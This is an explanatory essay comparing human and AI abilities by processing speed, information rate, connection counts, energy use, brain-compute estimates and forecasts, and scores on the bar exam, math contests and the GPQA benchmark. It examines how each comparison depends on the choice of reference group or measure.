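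Gwern's *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a programming task that a fast system finished in 1,500 milliseconds and lists ways to shorten that time, including terser programming languages, trimmed reasoning, models with fewer layers, and chips with the model built in. Combining them all might bring the time down to about 10 milliseconds. Taalas has since shown that building a model into a chip works, at least for a small model. Most of the other methods risk some loss of quality, and nobody has combined them all, so the 10-millisecond figure is speculative. But Gwern's broader point that no law of nature limits machines to the human pace is hard to dispute. Few people need a program written in milliseconds, but Gwern explains that in a contest such as high-speed trading, a simple system that always moves first can beat a cleverer one.

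### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measure human speed by what people do, and estimate that human behavior runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and a choice among N equally likely alternatives carries log₂N bits.

Zheng and Meister found rates between roughly 5 and 50 bits per second in a wide range of human activities, and contrasted them with the billion or so bits per second that the senses take in. One of their examples is a skilled typist, who types 120 words a minute, or about 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Another example is memorizing the order of a shuffled deck. The 52 cards have about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, which amounts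 to 226 bits, and the record holder memorized a deck in under 13 seconds, at about 18 bits per second.

The typist's figure depends on which alternatives count. Choosing freely among 26 letters would carry 4.7 bits per keystroke, or 47 bits per second at 10 keystrokes per second. Zheng and Meister have a good reason for preferring 10 bits per second, because typists slow down sharply when the text is random, which suggests that they rely on its predictability. But anyone who compares that figure with a machine's has to count the machine's alternatives in the same way. An ordinary text file uses 80 bits to store the 10 characters typed each second, so comparing 10 bits per second with the speed of an internet connection makes the person look eight times slower than a consistent count would.

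A language model's information rate also depends on how the bits are counted. At 50 tokens per second and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model could transmit up to 830 bits per second, 83 times the typist's rate. If the same text, written at the same speed, is counted as English at one bit per character and about four characters per token, the rate is 200 bits per second and the ratio is 20.

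Even when counted carefully, bits per second measure how fast people make and carry out choices, not how much thought goes into each one. A jury that returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty after a two-week trial has produced at most one bit, so by this measure it is about 12 million times slower than the typist.

### Timing the same task

A more useful comparison measures how long a person and a machine each take to do the same task to a set standard of quality. A reader replying to Erdil proposed nearly the same test, comparing times only on problems that both can solve. The reader estimated that, by this test, the models of 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people. Erdil objected that a calculator would then count as a faster thinker than GPT-4. That is a good argument against a single "speed of thought", but it does not weaken a claim about speed on one stated task.

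Whether a machine is faster than a person can depend on how well the task must be done. In 1997 the supercomputer Deep Blue played chess at about Garry Kasparov's level. Programs on home computers were weaker, and Erdil argued that they could reach that level only with far more time than the human player. A home computer was therefore faster than people at decent chess but slower at championship chess.

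Tokens per second can also be a misleading measure of how long a model takes to answer, because models use different numbers of tokens. A model that reasons for 16,000 tokens before answering takes about four minutes at 68 tokens per second and 21 seconds at 750 tokens per second. A model that reaches the same answer in 1,000 tokens takes only 15 seconds at 68 tokens per second. Measuring the total time with a stopwatch accounts for both speed and token count, includes time spent on wrong turns, and works equally well for people.

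The time to finish a task also includes waiting. *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026) describes a mode that generates tokens up to eight times faster, and notes that coding agents alternate between writing code and running tools to check it. If an agent spends a minute writing and a minute waiting for tests, writing eight times faster shortens the cycle from 120 seconds to 67.5, so the whole job goes less than twice as fast.

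Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a job can go s times faster and the rest can't, the whole job goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose that thinking takes up 80% of a research project and that experiments and meetings take up the rest. Thinking 10 times faster makes the project 3.6 times faster, and thinking 10,000 times faster makes it 5 times faster, so it hardly matters for this project whether Yudkowsky and Soares's number is right.

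Erdil's readers disagreed about how strongly this would hold back very fast machines. One gave the example of designing an engine. Even if a decade of design work took a day, building the prototypes might take a month and testing them another month. Ten rounds would then take 20 months instead of perhaps 100 years, a speedup of about 60. Another replied that fast thinkers would write better simulations, choose their experiments more carefully and avoid slow materials. Both could be right, since better planning would reduce the number of rounds but not the time needed for physical steps such as cooling metal.

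The limits therefore vary widely by field. Steinhardt expected mathematics to speed up most easily because it needs no laboratory, even for checking proofs. A clinical trial that follows patients for a year takes at least a year, however quickly the drug was designed.

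## Counting connections and energy

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped pioneer the neural networks behind chatbots, compared people and machines by counting their connections. A brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, while Hinton estimated that the technology behind ChatGPT has 500 billion to a trillion. Yet he said that GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. He suggested that it might have a "much better learning algorithm", as Hamilton (2023) reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*. In February 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar comparison about energy. When asked about AI's electricity use, he replied that a person needs 20 years of food "before you get smart".

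### Parameters and synapses

A chatbot's connections are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each one sets how strongly one part of the network affects another, which is roughly what a synapse does between two neurons. This analogy is closer than the one between digits and tokens, but a model applies the same parameters to every token it reads, whereas a synapse handles only the signals that pass through it. An image program can detect edges across a whole photograph with one small set of parameters, while the brain needs separate synapses for each part of the visual field. The brain also does things a chatbot doesn't. About four-fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and nobody knows how many of the brain's 100 trillion connections store the kind of facts a chatbot gets right.

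Saying that a model knows "hundreds of times more" than a person requires a way of counting knowledge. Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, puts the multiple at thousands instead of hundreds. A quiz can give almost any ratio. If everybody knows the answers, both sides score 100% and the ratio is 1. If the questions cover obscure points from every profession, a person might get 0.1% right and a model 50%, a ratio of 500. A quiz about the participants' relatives would favor the people. Few people would deny that GPT-4 could answer far more factual questions than any one person, but the size of the gap depends on the questions.

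A bigger problem with the inference about learning is that language models are trained on far more text than a person could read. Someone who read 240 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 20 would get through about 1.7 billion words. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an earlier model, on 300 billion tokens, or about 200 billion words, which is about 120 times as much. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion words, which is about 6,000 times as much. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4. If it lies between these two, GPT-4 was trained on hundreds or thousands of times more text than a person could read, and a learning method no better than the brain's could explain why it has hundreds of times more knowledge.

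Humans and language models may be suited to learning under different conditions. The tireless human reader has about 60,000 connections for every word read, while the largest Llama 3.1 model read about 25 words for each of its 405 billion connections, or parameters. A method that fits a vast amount of text into few connections could still be bad at learning from a little text.

Counting only words may be unfair to the machine, because people also learn from what they see and hear. If the senses take in about a billion bits per second, as Zheng and Meister estimate, 20 years of waking life supply about 4 × 10¹⁷ bits. Llama's training text contains at most 2.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this count the person received over 1,000 times more data. Most of that data is useful for physical skills such as catching a ball, rather than for learning facts such as the capital of Mongolia. To compare the learning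 methods themselves, researchers would have to give both learners the same material and then the same questions.

Hinton also argued that systems like GPT-4 learn new things very quickly once trained. Hamilton likens this to a physicist absorbing a new finding faster than a high school student. Here, at least, the comparison is between a trained machine and a trained person.

### Copies that pool what they learn

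Hinton has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on counting connections. A company can run thousands of exact copies of a model on different computers. Each copy processes different text and computes how its parameters should change. The computers average these changes and apply the result to every copy, so the copies stay identical and each one learns from all the text. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. They have to teach one another through words and examples, and Hinton describes education as "a slow and painful process".

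The advantage of pooling what many copies learn is mostly throughput. A single copy that read a thousand books in turn could learn about as much as a thousand copies that read them between them, but it would take longer. Pooling therefore explains how a model can get through 10 trillion words in months, but not whether it learns more than a person from each word. Pooling also has diminishing returns. Each copy's proposed change is a noisy estimate of the best one, and averaging n independent estimates reduces the noise only by a factor of √n, so 10,000 copies make the average 100 times less noisy. Companies also usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so the copies that talk to customers learn nothing lasting from one another until the company trains the model again.

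It is also unfair to compare a single person with a system that pools many people's knowledge. People pool knowledge through books, schools and the division of labor, and models got most of their knowledge from the results. A hospital's staff together know far more medicine than any one doctor. Even compared with a hospital, a model would have one clear advantage, because copying it takes minutes, while training another cardiologist takes a decade or more.

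### Twenty years of food

Altman was objecting to critics who compare the energy needed to train a model with the energy a person needs to answer one question. He said the "fair comparison" uses the energy an already trained model needs to answer a question (Business Today, 2026). On that measure, he said, AI had "probably" caught up already (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*).

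Altman also mentioned the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons ‘unfair’ bleats Sam Altman* (2026) took the claim about catching up to include that history, and objected that AI shares it, since people invented the computer. The objection is sound, because evolution counts toward both humans and AI and so can't favor either. But the claim about trained models and trained people doesn't depend on evolution.

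A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy daily, or about 17 megawatt-hours (MWh) over 20 years. The brain runs on about 20 watts and uses 3.5 MWh of this.

Training a large model takes far more energy than feeding a person to adulthood. Meta reported 30.84 million GPU-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, on chips rated at 700 watts. At full power, the chips would have used about 21,600 MWh, not counting cooling, which equals the food energy needed to raise 1,270 people to the age of 20. That training run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). At Llama's energy per operation, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 57,000 MWh, or the food energy needed to raise 3,300 people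 to the same age. Newer chips use less energy per operation, so the real figure for these Claude models is probably lower.

Whether 57,000 MWh is a lot depends on how many people use the model.

| Users sharing the training | Training energy per user | Time a person takes to eat as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57 MWh | 67 years |
| 1 million | 57 kilowatt-hours | 25 days |
| 1 billion | 57 watt-hours | 35 minutes |

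The 17 MWh that goes into a person's upbringing should also be divided among many answers. Over 40 years of work at 2,000 hours a year, it comes to about 210 watt-hours per working hour, or 18 for an answer that takes five minutes. If the model gives a billion answers a day for a year, its training adds only 0.16 watt-hours to each. At a million answers a day, training adds 156 watt-hours to each, far more than the person's 18.

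Altman's preferred comparison leaves out training. In June 2025 he put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a 20-watt brain uses in about a minute and a whole body in 13 seconds. If a person takes five minutes to answer a question, the brain alone uses 1.7 watt-hours, five times as much as ChatGPT. If the person knows the answer and gives it in ten seconds, the brain uses a sixth as much. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that the 0.34 figure predates GPT-5 and that energy use varies with the complexity of the request. A model that reasons for a long time or works as an agent could use many times more. Altman's "probably" is therefore reasonable for short pieces of writing that take people several minutes, but it doesn't extend to all answers.

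The quality of the answers matters too. If only half of them are usable, the energy per usable answer doubles to 0.68 watt-hours, which is still small. A person who spends three minutes checking an answer uses one watt-hour of brain energy, three times what the model used to write it.

All these figures count the person's food as energy used to answer questions, but the person would have eaten anyway. A brain uses only slightly more energy when it is thinking hard than when it is idle. If a chatbot answers a question that an employee would otherwise have answered, the employee still eats the same amount and the data center uses extra electricity. An engineer planning a power grid should therefore count nearly all of the chatbot's consumption as new demand, however little energy it uses per answer. Altman's comparison would be more relevant to a choice between raising more people and building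 more data centers, which few people face. In that case it would also need to include the energy used for farming, transport and cooking, which in rich countries is several times the energy in the food itself.

### How much computing is enough

Researchers have also tried to express the brain's abilities as computing power, usually in FLOP/s, or arithmetic operations per second. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform tasks as well as a brain does. This doesn't assume that neurons do arithmetic. Like Watt's horsepower, it compares the two by a job that both can do.

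Carlsmith gives most weight to estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A second method scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina. Carlsmith also briefly discusses a third method, which uses the brain's communication bandwidth.

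The remaining method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper bound on its computation. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a 20-watt brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation in an equivalent computation erases at least one bit, the brain does the equivalent of at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but thinks there is a less than 10% chance that matching the brain requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, and that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough.

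These estimates are very uncertain, and Carlsmith warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. They are also estimates of what would probably be enough, which may be more than the minimum, because a machine might do the same tasks more efficiently.

Fast arithmetic isn't sufficient either. In 2020 a $10,000 Nvidia chip reached about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer about 4 × 10¹⁷, but no machine came close to matching people across the full range of tasks. Computers also have to store data and move it quickly. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so the program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

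Whether a model is already "brain-sized" depends on the measure. The blog Cold Takes told readers to expect AI models comparable in "size" to the human brain within a decade or so. A model like the largest Llama 3.1 uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so at 50 tokens per second it needs about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which is within Carlsmith's range for the brain. But the brain still has about 250 times as many connections.

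### From brain power to dates

Carlsmith wrote the report partly to support forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when companies could afford to train transformative AI. Her estimate depended on the total computation needed for training, measured in FLOP, which is a rate in FLOP/s multiplied by a time. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain does the equivalent of about 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 20 years. Meta used about 60 times as much to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which still couldn't do many jobs that a 20-year-old can. The brain's 20-year total was therefore a poor guide to how much computation training would take.

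Cotra combined that total with other anchors, which were based on training a brain-sized network on tasks lasting seconds, weeks or years, or on repeating all the computation in the evolution of animals. Cotra gave the anchors 90% of the weight and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low. Cotra then projected how fast companies' spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of training methods would change, and forecast a date in the 2050s.

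Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews how this turned out. Cotra was nearly right about spending and computing prices, but expected better algorithms to make training only about 1.3 times more efficient each year, while the later estimate was 3 times. The low figure came mainly from a study of image classifiers, in which matching an early system took 44 times less computing after seven years. Cotra assumed even slower progress to allow for harder problems. Smaller errors also made the forecast too low, and effective compute (computing power adjusted for efficiency) grew 10.7 times a year instead of the expected 3.6.

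Closing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of a trillion) takes about 22 years at steady growth of 3.6 times a year, and about 12 years at 10.7 times a year. If the training requirement rises in proportion, moving from the bottom of Carlsmith's range to the top delays the date by about 7 years at the slower rate and 4 at the faster one. The growth rate thus mattered more than the brain estimate. A 2023 update of the model by Tom Davidson gave 2043 for artificial general intelligence. With the newer growth figures, it gives 2030.

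These growth figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16 to 60 times for models catching up to a level others have already reached, compared with 3 times in earlier research that covered only the first stage of training. Over two years, these rates would reduce the compute needed to between 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the original amount, so a fixed target based on the brain would soon be out of date at any of them.

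In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave further evidence that training compute is a weak guide to ability. It included Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets feedback, can raise ability without lowering the loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, although differences in the tests make comparisons between models less reliable.

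This pattern fits Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that algorithms deserve much of the credit. But a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest Claude models may have used more.

Computing power still matters, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, so doubling compute alone would speed up progress by 37%. Some algorithms also help little until training runs are large. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. Counts based on the brain could therefore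 help predict when companies would be able to afford very large training runs and the experiments behind them, but not how quickly researchers would learn to do more with the same computing power. Forecasters who want dates have since turned to trends in the tasks that models can complete.

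## GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

Exams avoid the problem with comparisons based on synapses or clock speeds, because people and machines answer the same questions and are scored on the same scale. The best-known exam result for a machine dates from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 along with its scores on more than 30 tests written for people. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, "around the top 10% of test takers". Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 213, in the bottom 10%.

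Most American states require people to pass a bar exam before they can practice law. The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states share, takes 12 hours over two days. Half the marks come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half from six essays and two longer tasks in which candidates use supplied materials to draft documents such as a legal memo. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, so GPT-4's score of 298 is a pass in every state that uses the exam. It may or may not be in the top 10%, depending on which test-takers it is compared with.

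### One score, four reference groups

The exam's publisher doesn't release percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Two law professors, Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, had run the simulated exam with colleagues from the legal AI company Casetext. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) reports that they took the 90th percentile from the results of Illinois's February 2019 bar exam. Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, objected to using February results. Most law graduates take the exam in July, and many who fail retake it in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were retaking the exam. Reuters put the state's latest pass rates at 43% for February and 68% for July.

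Martínez worked out where the same score would fall in other groups.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th–48th | 69th | 15th |

The first two rows come from Illinois's charts, which cover an exam similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam. The last two are estimates. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate.

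On those assumptions, about 62 of every 100 first-time candidates score below GPT-4, and about 30 score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 therefore outscores 32 of the 70 who pass, or 46%. Its percentile falls further on the written half, where about 42 candidates in 100 score below GPT-4 and about 31 score below 135, half the pass mark. GPT-4 outscores 11 of the remaining 69, or 16%. This figure is probably a little low, because a candidate with weak essays can still pass by doing well on the multiple-choice section.

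Small changes in score also cause large changes in percentile near the middle of a distribution, where many candidates have similar scores. Martínez estimated that losing nine points on the written half would drop GPT-4 from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time candidates. The wording of the prompt mattered about as much. When told only to answer the question, GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right, which put it at the 64th percentile of first-time candidates. Worked examples and fuller instructions raised this to 79.5%, or the 87th percentile, so the published score was not the best GPT-4 could do.

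GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5, regardless of the reference group. Martínez put GPT-3.5 at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so in that group GPT-4's improvement was 60 percentile points instead of 80, which is still very large from one model to the next.

The right row to use depends on the purpose. GPT-4 outscored about nine in ten of the people who took the Illinois exam in February 2019. The last row is closer to a comparison with lawyers, but it describes people who had just spent months preparing. Lawyers who passed 20 years ago might well do worse if they sat the exam now. On the other hand, candidates have little reason to aim above the pass mark. In Alexander (2024), *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez compares them to recruits who must run a mile in seven minutes and so don't train to run it faster. Some of the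 people GPT-4 beat could presumably have scored higher if they had had a reason to.

### How the essays were graded

Martínez repeated the multiple-choice section and got almost the same result as the original researchers, 75.6% correct against 75.7%. The written half is harder to check. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) explain that two of them, a law professor and a practicing attorney, agreed on the grades together, giving GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6.

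Official graders train for the job, follow a detailed scoring guide, and first grade 30 practice essays to make sure they agree with one another. Katz and colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers by real candidates, and they knew which answers were the model's. As a check, they sent samples to other lawyers, whose grades were as high or higher. They also converted GPT-4's grade of 4.2 out of 6 proportionally into 140 of the 200 points for the written half. Bar examiners rescale written grades to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 might have been worth more or less than 140 in a real sitting.

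Katz and colleagues acknowledged that they could not reproduce the official process, but thought grading errors were unlikely to change their conclusion. They are probably right that GPT-4 passed. By their count it scored 297, including 157 on multiple choice, so it needed only 113 points from the written half to reach the pass mark of 270. That corresponds to an average grade of about 3.4. Two lawyers would have had to overrate the answers by an average of 0.8 of a grade for GPT-4's correct score to be as low as 270, but a smaller error could still change its percentile.

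Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they also stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative because they threw out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither reason addresses the objection to using February candidates. If 298 were at the 90th percentile of first-time candidates, and scores were spread as Martínez assumed, the average score would be about 254. That is 33 points below Martínez's average and too low to pass in any state that uses the exam.

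### Why a pass says more about a person

The day after GPT-4's release, Illinois Institute of Technology's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023) said the result proved AI could "perform complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". That claim depends on whether bar exam scores predict an AI's performance on legal tasks, which no choice of reference group can settle.

For people, passing the bar exam is reasonable evidence of being able to do the job, partly because of the education that comes before it. A typical candidate has completed seven years of higher education, including law school. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes the same point about medical board exams, which come at the end of medical school and so imply a good deal of training.

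Skills tend to occur together in people, so when a person passes the bar exam, it is a sign of abilities that the exam doesn't test. Test makers have also checked the questions on people. Even for people, the exam is an imperfect guide, because it doesn't cover the law of any particular state and lawyers' daily work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

A model's skills can occur in combinations that are rare in people. In OpenAI's results, GPT-4 scored at the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, a test for applicants to graduate school, but between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on AP English Literature, an exam for high school students. The contrast is more striking because GRE candidates are older and better educated than AP candidates. Very few people who excel at the GRE verbal section would do so badly on the AP exam.

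Martínez also argued that the exam is closed-book for people but effectively open-book for GPT-4, which was trained on a huge amount of text. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people may also use whatever they have memorized, and OpenAI's check found none of the exam's questions in the training data. GPT-4's correct answers are still correct, though its training is a good reason to suspect that its legal knowledge was ahead of its other legal skills.

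### The case for dropping human tests

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue that researchers should stop treating these scores as measurements of human traits. They compare the practice to strapping a heart rate monitor to a robot arm, which has no pulse even though the monitor may show a number. Exam makers calibrate an exam on a particular population, they say, and somebody has to show that it still works outside that population.

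Their main requirement is called measurement invariance. Suppose that a test is meant to measure a trait ξ, such as legal reasoning. In the simplest model, a test-taker's score on question i is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where αᵢ is a baseline for the question, λᵢ is how strongly the score depends on the trait, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer. The test is invariant if two test-takers with the same ξ have the same chances of each score, whichever group they belong to. If λᵢ is large for people but close to zero for models, a high score is evidence of the trait in a person and almost no evidence of it in a model.

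Sühr and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4 a personality questionnaire 100 times. One item is about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. Open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers to this item among 470 people (factor loading λ = 0.60), but only about 6% for GPT-4 (λ = 0.25).

This is good evidence against reading a personality into GPT-4's answers, but weaker evidence about exams. The human variation came from differences between people, while GPT-4's came from random differences between runs of one model. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable. Unlike the bar exam, a personality questionnaire also has no correct answers.

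Their point about "false certification" bears more directly on law. They give the example of three lawyers whom a federal judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases generated by AI. A bar exam would probably not detect a tendency to invent cases, because the multiple-choice questions don't ask for citations and the longer tasks supply the sources. People who pass the exam rarely invent cases, so examiners have had little reason to test for it. Katz and colleagues also warned in their paper that GPT-4 might make up sources and that people should check its work.

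### A correct answer is still work

One reply is that a client who needs a memo cares whether the memo is right, not whether its author reasons about law as a human does. If a test consists of work that somebody wants done, a machine that answers correctly has done that work, whatever its other abilities. Measurement invariance matters only to people who want to infer something beyond the test from the score.

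The reply is strongest for tasks that resemble a lawyer's job. Few people would pay for GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions, and its percentile was lowest on the essays and memos, the parts of the bar exam closest to legal work.

Later models have done much better at written answers. *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* (Toohey, 2026) describes a study in which 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then graded answers without knowing whether a colleague or a language model had written them. The model's answer won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. If the professors' answers were drawn at random, this puts the model at the 75th percentile among them, and law professors are a far stronger reference group than February's bar candidates.

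Blind grading also removes one of the main doubts about the 2023 result. But 3,000 comparisons on 40 questions are much weaker evidence than comparisons on 3,000 separate questions, and all 40 came from one branch of law. Graders may also prefer an answer because it is clearer or more thorough. Those qualities help in teaching but do not guarantee that the answer states the law correctly.

### Contest scores and mathematical research

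Mathematics is a better test of whether exam scores can predict what machines will do outside exams. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a contest for American students in tenth grade or below, which OpenAI estimated was between the 6th and 12th percentiles. The contest has 25 five-option questions worth six points each, so a student guessing at random would also score 30 on average.

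Three years later, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (AFP, 2026) reported that systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (NDTV, 2026) reported that seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, so the systems outscored the other 659, or 99%. Countries send their best school students to the Olympiad, so the 99th percentile there is a much higher standard than on the AMC 10. But nobody can score above 100%, so the result can't show whether the systems were level with the top seven contestants or far ahead of them.

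After achieving such scores, AI went on to solve major open problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A computer-checked version of the proof followed within a day. Before then, a skeptic could reasonably have doubted that the scores were evidence of research ability, because contest problems have solutions that a student can find in a few hours, while a researcher may spend years on a problem without knowing whether it has a solution.

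Rising contest scores were thus a useful early sign, at least in mathematics. They do not show that a particular system's score predicts its research results, because the companies with the perfect Olympiad scores were not the company that proved the conjecture. Better training in long chains of reasoning probably improved both contest scores and research results. A forecaster can still use the scores, even though they do not cause the research results.

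The trend in models' scores was a better guide to later performance than the scores at any one time. GPT-4's 30 points reflected a weakness in mathematics that was gone within about three years. In 2022, Katz and Bommarito noticed how quickly successive models were improving on the bar exam's multiple-choice section and predicted that one could pass it within 18 months. GPT-4 did so in March 2023.

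### What remains open about legal practice

Law may not follow the same path as mathematics. A proof is a finished product that a computer can check without information about who wrote it or why. This makes mathematics an unusually good case for the view that producing a correct answer amounts to doing the work. Automatic checking also helps developers, who can train a model on many problems and reward it for correct answers. Legal advice can't be checked this way, because whether it was good can depend on a fact the client forgot to mention, or on a dispute that arises five years after the parties sign the contract.

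The contract-law study is evidence that models can now write better short answers than many experts, but it does not measure how they handle a case from the first interview to the judgment. Work samples from real legal files would come closer to measuring this if they recorded rare and serious errors as well as average quality. A candidate who ruins one of the six essays loses at most 20 points out of 400 and can still pass comfortably, whereas a lawyer can face sanctions for citing a single invented case.

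## Human scores on question-answering benchmarks

Thousands of people take the bar exam every year, so a model's score can be compared with theirs. Almost nobody would answer a benchmark written for machines unless its makers recruited them. Charts of AI progress show the recruits' average score as a horizontal line marked "human" or "expert", and reporters write about it when a model's score crosses that line. The line looks the same whether the recruits were specialists answering questions in their own field or online volunteers looking at a picture on a small screen.

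### The experts behind "PhD-level"

Claims that AI works at "PhD level" often rest on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 questions, each with four possible answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts who held or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field got 65% right, while non-experts got 34%, although they could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes on average. Guessing would score 25%. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes the non-experts as PhD candidates in other fields who had an incentive to do well, so they were hardly typical of the public.

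In The Transcript Desk's interview *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein explains that GPQA grew out of a worry about how people could trust a model's answers on subjects they don't know themselves. He therefore needed questions that clever outsiders couldn't answer by searching, which is why he tested such people. Neither they nor the experts were supposed to represent people in general.

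Most companies report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if both of the experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Selecting questions this way distorts the human scores. Suppose every expert had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly. On the questions that two experts both got right, their score would be 100%, but two new experts of the same ability would average 65%. The non-experts' score on the subset would be too low for the same reason.

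At least four expert scores are in circulation.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original experts | All of GPQA |
| Just under 70% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |
| 74% | Original experts, not counting mistakes they later recognized | All of GPQA |
| 81.2% | Original expert validators | Presumably Diamond |

Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* puts the 65% beside scores on Diamond, although that figure comes from the full set. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses 81.2%, according to R&D World. If that is the validators' own score on Diamond, the selection rule must have had exceptions, because a strict rule would have made their score 100%.

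The choice mattered in September 2024, when OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its model o1 was the first to beat human experts on Diamond. The model averaged 77.3% on a single try, above three of the scores in the table and below the fourth. OpenAI had the best claim to a fair comparison, because it recruited new experts after the questions had been chosen. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives their score as just under 70%. But OpenAI didn't state in the announcement how many experts took part or how long they had.

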